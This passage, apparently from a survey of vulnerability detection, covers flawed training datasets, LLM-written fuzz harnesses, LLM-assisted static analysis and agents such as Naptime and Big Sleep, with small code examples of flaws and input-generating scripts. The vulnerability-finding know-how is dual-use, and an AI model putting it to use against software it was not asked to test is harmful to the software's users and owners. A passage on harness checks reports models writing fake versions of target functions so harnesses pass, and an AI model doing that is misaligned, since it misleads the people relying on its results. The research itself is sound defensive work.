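The models did very badly on PrimeVul. StarCoder2, a language model for code with 7 billion parameters, had an F1 score of 68.26% when Ding and colleagues fine-tuned and tested it on BigVul. The BigVul-trained model scored 3.09% on PrimeVul, and a version fine-tuned on PrimeVul scored 18.05%. The drop from 68% to 18% is the fairer measure, because each of those scores comes from training and testing on the same dataset. Part of the drop comes from the lower proportion of vulnerable functions, which make up only 2.7% of PrimeVul's test set. That change alone would lower the F1 score of a detector with 68% precision and recall on BigVul to roughly 60%. The other 40 points or so must come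 from cleaner labels, the removal of duplicates, the split by date and harder examples.

Ding and colleagues also proposed a measure closer to practical use. They set each model's threshold so that it flagged at most 0.5% of safe functions, then measured the share of vulnerable functions it missed. StarCoder2 missed 89.64%. In the program with 1,000 functions, it would find one of the ten flaws and raise about five false alarms.

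Standard remedies improved detection only slightly. The researchers gave vulnerable examples up to 40 times the usual weight in training, and separately trained a model to separate its internal representations of vulnerable and safe functions. F1 scores rose by about three points, but the models still missed about 90% of flaws.

A last test used 564 pairs of functions, one vulnerable and the other its fixed version, that shared at least 80% of their text. StarCoder2 labelled both functions correctly in 2.30% of pairs and called both safe in 88.30%. GPT-4, which had no special training for the task, got 12.94% of pairs right when told to reason step by step, while random guessing got 22.70%. GPT-4 scored lower because it gave both functions the same answer in most pairs, usually "vulnerable", which counts as a failure. It reversed the labels in 8.33% of pairs, so when it gave different answers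 it was right about three times in five. That is slightly better than chance, but still useless to a developer who wants to know whether a fix worked.

### Functions without their callers

Better labels might not be enough. Ding and colleagues suspected that the task itself was impossible, because whether a function is vulnerable often depends on code elsewhere. Risse and colleagues tested this on the 300 functions whose labels they had checked, 100 each from BigVul, Devign and DiverseVul. Of these, 151 really were vulnerable. Two researchers then judged whether anyone could tell this from the function alone, and concluded that no one could for any of the 151.

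One of their examples is a function from TensorFlow Lite, Google's software for running neural networks on phones. It divides by `num_splits`, a number its caller supplies, and crashes if that number is zero. The function is safe if every caller checks for zero first. About 40% to 47% of the flaws depended on an argument in this way, and 43% to 52% depended on what another function does. The researchers also examined 90 functions labelled safe, and for 82 of them they could imagine a surrounding program that would make the function vulnerable.

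If a function alone doesn't show whether it is vulnerable, the high scores need another explanation. Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier only on how often each word occurs in a function, which leaves out word order and therefore nearly everything about what the code does. Training and testing took 30 minutes on a laptop. On BigVul it reached an F1 score of 86%, compared with 96% for the best published detector, and on Devign it reached 62%, compared with 68%. A model can therefore do well on these datasets by learning which words occur in code that people fix.

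The word-count results are strong evidence against the datasets, but Risse and colleagues acknowledge that they do not prove the published models relied on the same shortcut. On DiverseVul, the word-count classifier scored only 11% and the best model scored 48%, so that model was using more than word counts.

The finding about context is easier to overstate. By the researchers' standard, `read_records` needs context too, since another file might limit the count. Even so, a reader who sees an unchecked multiplication inside a memory request has good reason to investigate it. The 151 cases show that nobody can be certain from one function, but a detector that ranks functions for a person to review only needs to do better than chance. At a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, StarCoder2 caught about 10% of the vulnerable functions in PrimeVul, while random flagging would catch about 0.5%. Isolated functions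 seem to carry some signal, though part of it may again come from superficial features, and it is far too weak for a verdict of "vulnerable" or "safe".

Risse and colleagues discussed several possible solutions. A model could abstain when it cannot determine whether a function is vulnerable, but their evidence suggests it would then hardly ever answer. It could receive the whole project along with the function. Or it could produce a proof of concept, which would show that the vulnerability is real without needing a label.

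### Training a model to reason about flaws

Some researchers kept the labelled data and changed the training. *Learning to Focus* (2025) presents FocusVul, in which a separate module selects the relevant part of the code and a language model then classifies only that part. The module was trained on 6,443 of PrimeVul's pairs, with the lines changed by each fix treated as the relevant ones. This applies the old assumption about changed functions to individual lines, and a fix can change harmless lines too.

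Other work taught models to reason before answering. An earlier result had hinted that this would help. GPT-4's score on the PrimeVul pairs rose from 5.14% to 12.94% when it reasoned step by step instead of working from two examples. Small models commonly learn to reason in two ways. In distillation, a large model writes out its reasoning about many problems, and the small model trains on the texts that reach the right answer. In reinforcement learning with a checkable reward, the model makes several attempts at a problem, a program scores the final answers, and training makes the better attempts more likely.

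Both methods rely on correct answers, so bad labels can do as much harm here as in the older classifiers. If the reward comes from BigVul's labels, training repeatedly rewards the model for inventing flaws in harmless functions that BigVul labels as vulnerable. A crash under AddressSanitizer would be a much more reliable basis for the reward, but only for memory errors in programs that can be run.

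*VulnLLM-R* (2025) describes a small reasoning model trained to detect vulnerabilities, and reports that it beat the leading commercial models of the time. An agent built around the model supplies missing context by using CodeQL, GitHub's tool for querying code, to fetch the call paths and related functions for each function it examines. On five real projects, the agent outperformed CodeQL alone, the fuzzer AFL++ and two tools that use language models. It also found 15 zero-days in current software, which are better evidence than any F1 score because they don't depend on a dataset's labels.

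Fine-tuning has not always helped. When Ding and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on PrimeVul, the share of pairs it labelled correctly fell from about 6% to 1.24%. Most functions in the training data were safe, and the model had learned to answer "safe" most of the time. *VulnLLM-R* suggests that training on reasoning works better than training on labels alone, at least for a small model.

By 2026 large general-purpose models could find real flaws without any such training. Bajaj and colleagues used versions of Claude Opus and GPT with no security specialization to find vulnerabilities in operating system kernels, firmware and web applications. Their agents worked best when they followed a structured process of studying the program, proposing a flaw and then trying to confirm it, often by running code. A single request to find the vulnerabilities worked less well.

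These results are hard to compare with those of *VulnLLM-R* because the programs were different, the general models were newer and much larger, and human experts helped with some of the work. A small specialized model may still make sense for screening every function in a large project, where cost matters most. But both systems could use code outside the function they were checking, which most of the earlier classifiers could not do however well researchers trained them.

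## From 2023: language models write harnesses, inputs and constraints

A fuzzer needs no labelled examples, because a crash under AddressSanitizer shows that something went wrong. But it can test only the code that a harness calls. Google (2023) wrote that OSS-Fuzz covered only about 30% of a project's code on average, and that adding harnesses seemed the most effective way to raise that coverage. People, often volunteers, had to write each harness by hand, so Google tried having a language model write them.

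A harness for `read_records` might look like this.

```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size)
{
    struct conn c = {0};          /* start with every field empty */
    set_input(&c, data, size);    /* these bytes replace the network */
    c.state = READY;              /* skip the handshake */
    read_records(&c);
    free(c.table);                /* give the memory back */
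    return 0;
}
```

The fuzzer calls this function repeatedly with different bytes. The code is short, but its author has to know how to set up a connection without a network, what state the connection must be in, and which code frees the table. In a large library, those facts may be scattered over many files.

### From an uncovered function to a crash

Google's system uses a tool called Fuzz Introspector to pick a promising function that existing harnesses hardly reach, then builds a prompt. In an example from Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024), the target function decodes base64, a way of writing binary data as text. The prompt contains the function's declaration, its source code and the code of functions that call it.

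A function's callers show how to prepare its arguments, which helps a model write a valid harness. *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 85 functions. GPT-5 Mini wrote valid harnesses for 49 of them when given little more than the function's declaration, and for 67 when also given header files and examples of use.

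Next the system compiles the draft. If this fails, as it often does, the system sends the error messages back to the model, which writes a corrected version. In one of Google's examples, the model had used a type, `MultiPartFile`, that the compiler could not find in the library. Once the harness compiles, the system runs it briefly, because a harness that crashes immediately is probably faulty itself. A harness for the database SQLite crashed this way when it tried to open data in a table that didn't exist, and the model fixed it by creating the table first.

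A harness that passes the earlier checks then gets a long fuzzing run. If the harness crashes, the model receives the crash report, the harness and the relevant project code, and must determine whether the bug is in the harness or the project. In one case, AddressSanitizer reported a use-after-free in snappy, a compression library. The model correctly traced the bug to the harness, which had freed data that snappy still had to read.

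In 2023 the model only drafted harnesses and fixed compilation errors. The first harnesses did not compile, but after several rounds of prompt changes, projects gained between 1.5 and 31 percentage points of coverage. The largest gain was in tinyxml2, a small XML parser, where coverage rose from 38% to 69%. Google estimated that a person would have needed at least a day to match that gain. Another harness rediscovered CVE-2022-3602, a known flaw in a part of OpenSSL that no earlier harness had reached.

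Google (2024) released the system as open source that January. By then its harnesses had also exposed two new flaws, in cJSON and libplist, according to Dark Reading. By November 2024 it had added more than 370,000 lines of coverage across 272 C and C++ projects and found 26 new vulnerabilities. OSS-Fuzz had already fuzzed these projects for hundreds of thousands of hours.

The best known of the 26 is CVE-2024-9143, an out-of-bounds write in OpenSSL that could crash a program or let an attacker run code. The Hacker News (2024) gave it a medium severity score of 4.3 out of 10. Google reported the flaw on 16 September 2024, and a fix came out a month later. The flaw had probably existed for two decades, and Google wrote that the existing human-written harnesses could not have found it.

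Most of the new coverage led to no reported flaws, at least at first. The 26 flaws amount to about one per 14,000 newly covered lines, and at least 246 of the 272 projects gained coverage without a reported flaw. Google expected to find more among crashes it hadn't yet sorted, but its page for the system lists only 30 bugs. One of the flaws in cJSON was in a function that already had a human-written harness, so a second harness for the same function can be useful.

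PromptFuzz (Lyu and colleagues, 2024) goes further by writing many harnesses for one library. Each prompt names a different combination of the library's functions, and the system favours combinations that lead to new branches, much as a fuzzer favours inputs that do. It reached 1.61 times the branch coverage of OSS-Fuzz on 14 libraries, according to *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

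Google has kept OSS-Fuzz running even though agents can now look for flaws by reading code. In July 2026 it began attaching model-written patches to some reports. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) argues that agents can't replace fuzzing because they produce too many false reports and cost too much to run continuously on large projects. The two methods also seem to find different flaws. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) found only partial overlap between the flaws each had reported in Chrome's JavaScript engine.

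### Inputs, and scripts that make them

A good harness may still find nothing if the fuzzer can't produce valid inputs. Sheng and colleagues took 14 harnesses that had produced no crashes, gave them seeds from a purpose-built generator, and found five more bugs.

Fuzz4All, by Xia and colleagues (2024), uses language models to write test inputs for compilers and similar tools that take programs as input. A large model condenses the documentation into a short prompt, and a smaller model then writes programs in a loop. Each new prompt includes an earlier program and an instruction to write a new one, alter the earlier one, or write another with the same meaning. The system found 98 bugs in compilers and other tools, and developers confirmed 64 of them as new, though most compiler bugs are not vulnerabilities.

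ChatAFL, by Meng and colleagues (2024), is designed for network servers, where the order of messages matters as much as their content. Many protocols have public standards that appear in a model's training data. ChatAFL first has the model write out the format of each message type, so the fuzzer can change the variable fields and leave the rest intact. It also has the model add missing message types to the seeds. When the fuzzer stops making progress, ChatAFL gives the model the exchange so far and asks for a next message that might move the server into a new state. This approach suits servers with a handshake like the one before `read_records`.

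ChatAFL found nine previously unknown vulnerabilities, while AFLNet, the fuzzer it extends, found three of them. ChatAFL exercised about 48% more transitions between server states than AFLNet but only about 6% more code, so code coverage alone would not have shown most of the improvement.

Several finalists in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge combined these ideas. Zhang and colleagues report that three teams explored having models write grammars or programs that generate and alter inputs. While the fuzzers were running, Team Atlanta's system prompted models for dictionaries, which are lists of strings that a format is likely to contain. Shellphish had models add annotations that expose the program's state to the fuzzer. In `read_records`, an annotation could report the largest `count` so far. The fuzzer would then keep inputs that raise that maximum, even if they reach no new branch.

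Asking a model to write seeds as Python scripts, as six of the finalists did, has clear advantages over asking for the inputs themselves. A language model produces text, and many file formats contain bytes that don't correspond to any readable character. Formats also contain lengths and checksums, which a model easily gets wrong but a script calculates exactly. A script of a few lines can also produce the huge input that the libxml2 flaw from the first section needs, which no model could write out. If the input doesn't work, the model can correct one line of the script and run it again.

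### A branch that stops the fuzzer

Language models can make up for some of the weaknesses of symbolic execution. They can suggest which of the many paths are worth solving, write a simple substitute for a library function that the solver can't analyze, or propose an input directly when the solver can't find one.

Atlantis, the system that Team Atlanta built, has both a solver and models that propose inputs. It won the AI Cyber Challenge in 2025, as Kim, Han and colleagues (2025), in *ATLANTIS*, describe. Suppose a program reads a four-byte tag from a message and continues only if this condition holds:

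```c
if (tag == 0x52454353)     /* the letters RECS */
```

Random changes will almost never produce this tag. For C programs, Atlantis uses a concolic engine based on SymCC, a compiler that adds code to the program under test. As the program runs on an ordinary message, the added code builds a formula showing how each value depends on the input. If the tag's bytes are *b*₁ to *b*₄, the formula is

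tag = 2²⁴*b*₁ + 2¹⁶*b*₂ + 2⁸*b*₃ + *b*₄.

This message has the wrong tag, so the run takes the other side of the branch. The engine uses the solver to find bytes that make the formula equal 0x52454353, and the solver returns 0x52, 0x45, 0x43 and 0x53. The engine puts these bytes into the message, which gives the fuzzers a starting input that passes the check.

Now suppose the sender compresses the whole message. The formula for the tag has to describe the decompression as well, in which almost every step depends on earlier bits of the input, and the solver may well run out of time. Atlantis also has language-model agents that write inputs for branches the fuzzers can't pass. An agent that sees the call to the compression library could write something like this:

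```python
import struct, sys, zlib
body = struct.pack(">II", 0x52454353, 3) + bytes(3 * 16)
sys.stdout.buffer.write(zlib.compress(body))
```

The script writes the tag, a count of three and three empty records, then compresses them. This avoids the solver's problem, because compressing a known message is much easier than working backwards through the decompression. The agent could have misread the format, but running the program shows whether the input passed the check, so a wrong guess does little harm.

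The solver is still better than a language model when a condition involves a lot of exact arithmetic and no familiar format. Even so, only one of the seven finalists, Atlanta, built concolic engines, while four, including Atlanta, had models write inputs for blocked branches.

### Crashes caused by the harness

If a model wrote a harness for `read_records` but left out the code that clears the connection and sets its state, the function would return immediately without setting `table`. The harness would then free whatever address was in that field. AddressSanitizer would report a real memory error, but one caused by the harness rather than by `read_records`.

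False crashes are common. Yang and colleagues built an improved system, HarnessAgent, and used it to write 1,854 working harnesses for functions in 11 libraries. Fuzzing with each harness for an hour produced 15 real bugs and 43 false crashes in total. All nine crashes in libpcap, which captures network traffic, were false. Some harnesses called functions before the library was ready, some freed memory that the library still owned, and others passed arguments that no correct caller would use. HarnessAgent also targeted internal functions, which can reasonably rely on the rest of the library to check their arguments.

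Other systems have also produced many false crashes. Sheng and colleagues cite a false-crash rate of 51% for Hopper, an earlier tool that builds harnesses by trial and error, without a language model. For CKGFuzzer, which uses a language model, they report that 84.4% of 199 crashes came from misuse of the library. PromptFuzz did better, with 33 real bugs among 49 crashes.

A faulty harness can also run without crashing and test nothing. Yang and colleagues found that models sometimes wrote a fake version of a function they couldn't call properly, and the harness still passed the usual checks. Given little context, DeepSeek V3.2 did this in 24 of the 61 harnesses that passed. The researchers now reject any harness that defines a function with the target's name. This catches fake versions of the target but would miss a fake helper function with a new name.

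One remedy is to have a model judge the crashes afterwards. Sheng and colleagues report that in PromeFuzz, another harness generator, this raised the share of real bugs among reported crashes from 2.7% to 89.7%. Their own system, QuartetFuzz, tries to correct the harness before the main fuzzing run. An agent first reads a function's documentation, callers and tests to work out the rules for using it, and records the file and line that support each rule. After writing the harness, the agent tests it with inputs designed to expose mistakes, and uses a debugger to confirm that execution reaches the target. QuartetFuzz also gives priority to public functions over internal ones.

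On 23 projects, the tests before the main run produced 81 crashes. The system attributed 44 to its own harnesses, which it then repaired, so even careful preparation had not prevented misuse. It then submitted 42 reports, including the five from the added seeds. Maintainers confirmed or fixed 29 and rejected two. Sheng and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 4.8%, which counts the 11 unanswered reports as correct. Among the 31 answered reports, the rate is 6.5%, still far below that of the earlier systems.

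They also compared harness generators on 100 functions that already had good human-written harnesses, using the same model throughout. QuartetFuzz produced working harnesses for 96 of them and matched the human average of 17.7% line coverage. Google's system produced 64, with 10.8% coverage. When the researchers turned off QuartetFuzz's attacks on the harness, its total fell to 84 because 12 harnesses compiled and ran but never reached their target.

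People make these mistakes too. Sheng and colleagues checked 586 harnesses already running in OSS-Fuzz and reported faults in 53, of which maintainers confirmed 45. Fourteen of the faulty harnesses caused false crashes. A harness for OpenSSL called functions in the wrong order. After the researchers corrected it, the fuzzer found an out-of-bounds read that had been in the library's DES cipher code for more than 25 years.

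## From 2023: language models combined with static analysis

Static analyzers need no harness, but they produce many false reports and find only the kinds of flaw that someone has specified. Starting in 2023, researchers used language models to reduce both problems. Some systems use the model to sort the analyzer's alarms, others to identify the functions relevant to the analysis, and others to write new checks for the analyzer to run. More recently, models have also traced data through whole projects without an analyzer.

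### Sorting the alarms

The analyzer UBITect searches the Linux kernel for variables that the code uses before giving them a value. Its fast first stage raised about 140,000 alarms, most of them false. A second stage used symbolic execution to test whether the code path behind each alarm could actually run, but it ran out of time or memory on about 53,000 alarms, which UBITect discarded. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) presents LLift, a system that gives such undecided alarms to GPT-4.

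One false alarm concerned code that reads a network address:

```c
if (sscanf(str, "%u.%u.%u.%u%n", &a, &b, &c, &d, &n) >= 4) {
    /* use a, b, c and d */
}
```

The function `sscanf` fills in the variables in order and returns how many it filled, so `a` to `d` all have values whenever the condition holds. UBITect's first stage ignored the condition, and its symbolic execution got stuck in a loop inside `sscanf`. In LLift, the model first identifies which call should set the variables and what condition must hold for them to be used, here that `sscanf` returns at least 4. It then works out which variables the call must have set if that condition holds. The model can request the code of other functions, and it rechecks its answers against a list of rules. LLift runs each case several times and takes the majority answer.

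LLift reported 26 of 1,000 randomly chosen alarms, and 13 of those 26 were real bugs. If that sample is typical, the 53,000 discarded alarms included about 700 real bugs.

A filter can also discard real bugs. The researchers checked 300 of the alarms that LLift had rejected and found no real bugs. Those 300 were less than half of the rejected alarms, so the check could have missed a few real bugs. LLift also kept all 52 bugs that UBITect had already found, though these were easy cases in which the program used the variable unconditionally.

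The researchers' choice of prompts made a large difference. They tried several versions of LLift on 40 alarms that included the 13 real bugs. GPT-4 caught only two of the 13 when they simply asked it to check the code, and six when they used every step except the rechecking. The full version caught all 13, but LLift had found those bugs in the first place, so this test gives little evidence of what it misses. Even with the full set of steps, two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, each rejected at least one real bug that GPT-4 kept.

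*With a Little Help from My LLM Friends* (2025) also found that results depended on the model. It tested how well several models sorted alarms about Java programs from Semgrep, an analyzer that matches patterns in code. Some models made the results less accurate than Semgrep's own, though newer models did better. Even a perfect filter can't find a flaw that the analyzer didn't report.

### Labelling sources and sinks

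Taint analysis misses a flaw if the relevant function is not listed as a source or sink. CodeQL comes with hand-written lists for more than 360 Java library modules, but many projects use functions missing from them. *IRIS* (Li, Dutta and Naik, 2024) used a language model to write the lists for each project.

Zip4j, a Java library for ZIP archives, had a path-traversal flaw, which lets an attacker reach files outside the intended folder. Simplified code with this kind of flaw looks like this:

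```java
String name = entry.getName();           // comes from the archive
File target = new File(folder, name);    // may lie outside the folder
copy(zip.getInputStream(entry), target);
```

A file name in an archive can contain `../`, which means the folder above. If the program extracting the archive doesn't check the name, an attacker can make it write a file outside the folder the user chose.

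IRIS first uses CodeQL to list the library functions that the project calls and the project's own public functions that other programs might call with untrusted data. For Zip4j, this gave 532 candidates. IRIS then sends the candidates to the model in batches, with a description of path traversal, and the model labels the sources and sinks. In the code above, the result of `getName` is a source and the name passed to `File` is a sink. In one run on Zip4j, Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, labelled 6 sources and 34 sinks.

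Those labels give 204 possible pairs of source and sink. IRIS inserts the labels into a CodeQL query for path traversal, which reports only the pairs where data can flow from the source to the sink. The query also drops a path if the data becomes a number on the way or passes through a known safety check.

Finally, the model judges each remaining path. Its prompt includes the five lines on either side of the source and of the sink, and up to ten of the steps between them. IRIS gives priority to steps that call a function, since the function may contain a check. The model explains its reasoning before giving a verdict. If it rejects a path because the source or sink is wrong, IRIS can also drop other paths that use the same label.

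Li, Dutta and Naik tested IRIS on 120 known flaws in Java projects that averaged 300,000 lines of code. IRIS with GPT-4 found 55 of them, and CodeQL alone found 27. For path traversal the totals were 31 and 22, and for code injection they were 8 and 0. IRIS needed GPT-4's labels for both sources and sinks to find all 55. It found 36 with GPT-4's sources and CodeQL's sinks, and 24 with CodeQL's sources and GPT-4's sinks.

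On average, 85% of the paths that IRIS reported in a project counted as false, compared with 90% for CodeQL. These figures are probably too high, because a path counted as true only if it passed through code that the developers had changed to fix the known flaw. For example, Zip4j has two paths that could lead to path traversal, but only one passes through the repaired function, so the other counted as false. When the researchers examined 50 random alarms from IRIS, they judged that 27 showed a potential opening for an attacker, which would make 46% false. These openings were not confirmed flaws, so the real rate may lie between 46% and 85%. IRIS also found four previously unknown flaws in current projects, none of which CodeQL found on its own.

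A small model, DeepSeekCoder 7B, found 52 of the known flaws, nearly as many as GPT-4, but 95% of its reported paths counted as false. The last step improved precision only with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the larger Llama 3 model, and it made the results worse with the smaller models.

IRIS still has CodeQL's limitations. If a program writes untrusted data to a temporary file and later reads it back, CodeQL can't track the data, and better labels don't help. IRIS also needs a query template for each class of flaw, as *QLCoder* (2025) points out. Version 2, released in July 2025, added seven classes, according to the *IRIS* project page. But many flaws in C and C++ depend on when the program frees memory or on whether two pointers refer to the same memory, and taint analysis captures neither, according to *ARQ* (2026).

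### Writing checkers from old fixes

*KNighter* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write checks for a static analyzer. The system starts from a patch that fixed a bug in the Linux kernel and produces a checker that searches the rest of the kernel for similar bugs. This automates variant analysis, which agents later did by reading code directly.

One patch added a missing check for the failure of `devm_kzalloc`, a function that reserves memory for a driver. When the function fails, it returns a null pointer, which points to nothing, and a driver that tries to use that pointer can crash the system. `devm_kzalloc` appears in the kernel more than 7,000 times, so having a model read every use would be expensive, while a checker can examine them all on ordinary processors.

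The model describes the mistake that the patch fixed, plans how to detect it, and writes a checker for the Clang Static Analyzer, which follows possible paths through C code. If the checker doesn't compile, the model repairs it. KNighter then runs the checker on the code before and after the patch and keeps it only if the patched code produces fewer warnings.

Next, the checker scans the whole kernel. If it gives 20 or more warnings, a model examines five of them, and if more than one is false, KNighter revises the checker. An early version of the `devm_kzalloc` checker gave a false warning about a driver that tested its pointer with `if (unlikely(!pmx))`. The word `unlikely` is only a hint to the compiler, but it kept the checker from recognizing the test.

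KNighter produced 37 usable checkers from 61 patches. A model then removed the checkers' reports that it classified as false, leaving 90. Of these, 61 were real bugs and 29 were false, a false-positive rate of 32.2%. The rate for the checkers alone could well be higher, since this figure was measured after the model's filtering.

Another 100 patches for null-pointer bugs brought the total to 92 new bugs, which had been in the kernel for 4.3 years on average. Developers confirmed 77 and fixed 57. Only 16 received CVE numbers, so not all 92 should be counted as vulnerabilities.

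KNighter failed to produce a valid checker for four of the seven use-after-free patches and three of the five buffer-overflow patches. *Neuro-symbolic Static Analysis with LLM-generated Vulnerability Patterns* (2025) attributes part of KNighter's weakness to the Clang analyzer, where checks that span several functions are complex and hard for a model to write correctly. KNighter did find a use-after-free in a network driver, CVE-2025-21715, but the driver freed the memory and used it again within one function.

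Other systems, such as QLCoder, have models write complete CodeQL queries. According to *Less Is More* (2026), QLCoder's agent did worse when it could compile and run queries without restriction, because it did so too often.

### Following the data without an analyzer

In RepoAudit, the model itself follows data across functions and files. To look for a memory leak, for example, it starts by reading a function that reserves memory. It then chooses which calling or called functions to read next, to see whether any of them frees the memory. If it finds a path that never frees the memory, RepoAudit checks the path before reporting it.

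*LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared these systems on known flaws. It also tested Codex and Claude Code, general coding agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that can search files and run commands. Claude Code used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the other systems that rely on a language model used GPT-5.4. The table omits 50 Java resource leaks, which IRIS and RepoAudit do not cover.

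| Tool | Memory and pointer flaws in C and C++, out of 110 | Path-traversal and injection flaws in Java, out of 105 |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 15 | 17 |
| KNighter | 0 | – |
| RepoAudit | 2 | – |
| IRIS | – | 33 |
| Codex | 66 | 60 |
| Claude Code | 65 | 82 |

KNighter found none of these flaws, but its checkers came from only 18 patches and could find only similar mistakes. The agents may have had an advantage, since their training data could have included some of the flaws, which were public. But RepoAudit used the same model as Codex, so training data alone can't explain why Codex found so many more.

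Most of the missed flaws in C and C++ involved functions the tools did not recognize as relevant, or calls to relevant functions that they never examined. The researchers therefore gave four tools the names of the functions each project uses to reserve and free memory, and repeated the test on 50 memory leaks. CodeQL found 28 leaks, up from 3, RepoAudit 24, up from 0, Codex 45, up from 34, and Claude Code 48, up from 40. Missing names explain much of the difference between the tools, but RepoAudit still found only about half as many leaks as Codex. Its fixed prompts often produced descriptions of paths that were incomplete or that its own software could not read.

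With a newer model, IRIS raised fewer false alarms but also found fewer real flaws. It found 43 of the 105 Java flaws with GPT-4 and 33 with GPT-5.4, while its warnings fell from 801 to 443. GPT-5.4 may have labelled fewer sources and sinks or rejected more real paths at the end, but the totals don't show which.

The researchers also ran the tools on 24 current projects and parts of projects. Codex gave 44 warnings, of which 9 were false, and Claude Code gave 131, of which 103 were false. In the Java projects, 79% of IRIS's warnings and 77% of CodeQL's were false. However, Codex was used to classify all the warnings as true or false, including its own. People checked 621 of these classifications and agreed with 94%, but Codex's low rate of false warnings still needs to be tested with an independent judge.

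Without an analyzer, the agents tended to miss flaws in large files. File size made little difference to IRIS, because CodeQL processes a file of any length. In a file of more than 17,000 lines, neither agent identified that the function `nlmsg_new` reserves memory, so both missed a leak. Claude Code missed another leak, in the image-processing program ImageMagick, because it found the line that frees the memory but not that the function could return before reaching it.

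## 2024 to mid-2025: the first unknown flaws found by agents

The coding agents in that comparison ran on models from 2026. In 2023 and early 2024, language models gave unreliable answers when researchers showed them code and asked whether it was vulnerable. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)* (Ullah, Han and colleagues, 2023) tested eight models on 228 pieces of code. One piece, which prepared text for a web page, reserved four bytes for each character but turned `&` into the five characters `&amp;`, so a string of ampersands overflowed the buffer. Google's codechat-bison called this code vulnerable in one run, but for the wrong reason, and called it safe in another.

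The models also relied heavily on names. They were more likely to judge a function safe if its name contained "non_vulnerable", and a harmless call to `strcat`, a function known to be risky, led them to report an overflow. Such changes led to wrong answers in 17% of cases for GPT-4 and 26% for Google's PaLM 2.

*A Comprehensive Study of the Capabilities of Large Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (Steenhoek, Alam and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 models on 50 vulnerable functions and their fixed versions. The models' accuracy, averaged over the two classes (vulnerable and fixed), was between 50% and 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. They failed to tell the two versions of a function apart in 76% of cases. The researchers read 287 of the models' explanations and found errors in 57% of them. The models had particular trouble recognizing the checks that make code safe, such as a limit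 on `count` in `read_records`.

### Naptime and the agent loop

None of these tests let a model run the code to check its answer. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for zero-days, thought such tests understated the models' abilities. They pointed to Meta's CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, in which the model was given a C++ program and had to reply with only an input that would break it, with no reasoning and no second try.

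Their own system, Project Naptime, gave the model four tools. A code browser showed the source of any function and listed the places that used it. A Python tool did exact arithmetic and built inputs. A debugger ran the program, compiled with AddressSanitizer, and could pause at a chosen line to show the values of variables. The model used a reporter to give up or to claim success. If it claimed success, a separate controller checked that the program crashed.

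In one published run, GPT-4 examined a small program that reads a number, then a length, then a string of that length. After reading the relevant functions, it found that the program copied the string into a 32-byte buffer without checking its size. It used Python to build an input with the length 40 followed by 40 letters, but left out the first number. The program therefore read 40 as that number and the first four letters as the length, which came to more than a billion, and stopped with the message "couldn't read string". GPT-4 identified the misalignment from the program's output, added the missing number and tried again. This time AddressSanitizer reported an overflow. With Meta's prompt, GPT-4 had answered with just a string of letters, which fails for much the same reason.

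Most later agents are built around this loop. The model forms a hypothesis about a flaw, tests it by running something, and uses the result to revise the hypothesis or the input. Glazunov and Brand had hoped that a model would consider several hypotheses within one run, but this proved very inefficient, so they started several independent runs and the controller picked out any that succeeded.

The table compares Naptime with a plain prompt, allowing 20 attempts for each. A score of 1.00 means the model solved every task. The memory-corruption scores come from a corrected version of the test, because Glazunov and Brand found that many of the original programs also contained an unintended crash that was easy to trigger.

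| Model | Buffer overflow, plain prompt | Buffer overflow, Naptime | Memory corruption, plain prompt | Memory corruption, Naptime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.58 |

Glazunov and Brand advertised an improvement of up to 20 times, from 0.05 to 1.00, but the lower score came from a single attempt with the plain prompt. With the same number of attempts, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose fivefold on buffer overflows and by less on memory corruption. GPT-3.5 Turbo hardly benefited. Smaller models had trouble using several tools in sequence without a mistake, and some failed to infer that the task was to exploit a flaw. When the prompt stated this, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score on buffer overflows rose from 0.26 to 0.72.

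The test programs were also much easier to search for flaws than real software. Each was short, was guaranteed to contain a flaw, and took its input from a known place. Glazunov and Brand wrote that the tools had to improve substantially before they could matter to a security researcher's daily work, a large part of which is deciding where to look.

### Variant analysis and the SQLite flaw

Variant analysis starts from a known flaw, so an agent does not have to consider every kind of mistake in every file. Suppose a developer fixes `read_records` by limiting `count`. The fix shows that the code multiplied a number chosen by the sender without checking it, and an agent can look for other code that does the same. It has a fair chance of finding some, because programmers copy code and repeat their misunderstandings. Attackers use the method too. Google Project Zero (2024) noted that they kept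 exploiting variants of patched flaws, and concluded that fuzzing was not catching these variants.

By then Naptime had become Big Sleep, a joint project with the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. The team chose the database engine SQLite for its first extensive test on real software. The researchers collected recent changes to SQLite's code and removed the trivial ones by hand. They gave the agent the description and text of a change and asked it to find related problems that might remain.

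One change affected queries on virtual tables, whose rows a program computes instead of storing. The agent, which ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, identified a possible remaining flaw in how SQLite handled some conditions in these queries. It adapted a test that came with the change, but the test needed an extension that this copy of SQLite lacked. It then searched the source for a built-in virtual table, chose `generate_series`, which produces a list of numbers, and wrote a query for it that crashed SQLite.

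The flaw was in the function that plans queries on `generate_series`. In simplified form:

```c
int aIdx[7];
/* for each condition in the query: */
iCol = pConstraint->iColumn - 1;     /* should give 0, 1 or 2 */
assert(iCol >= 0 && iCol <= 2);      /* absent from release builds */
aIdx[iCol] = i;
```

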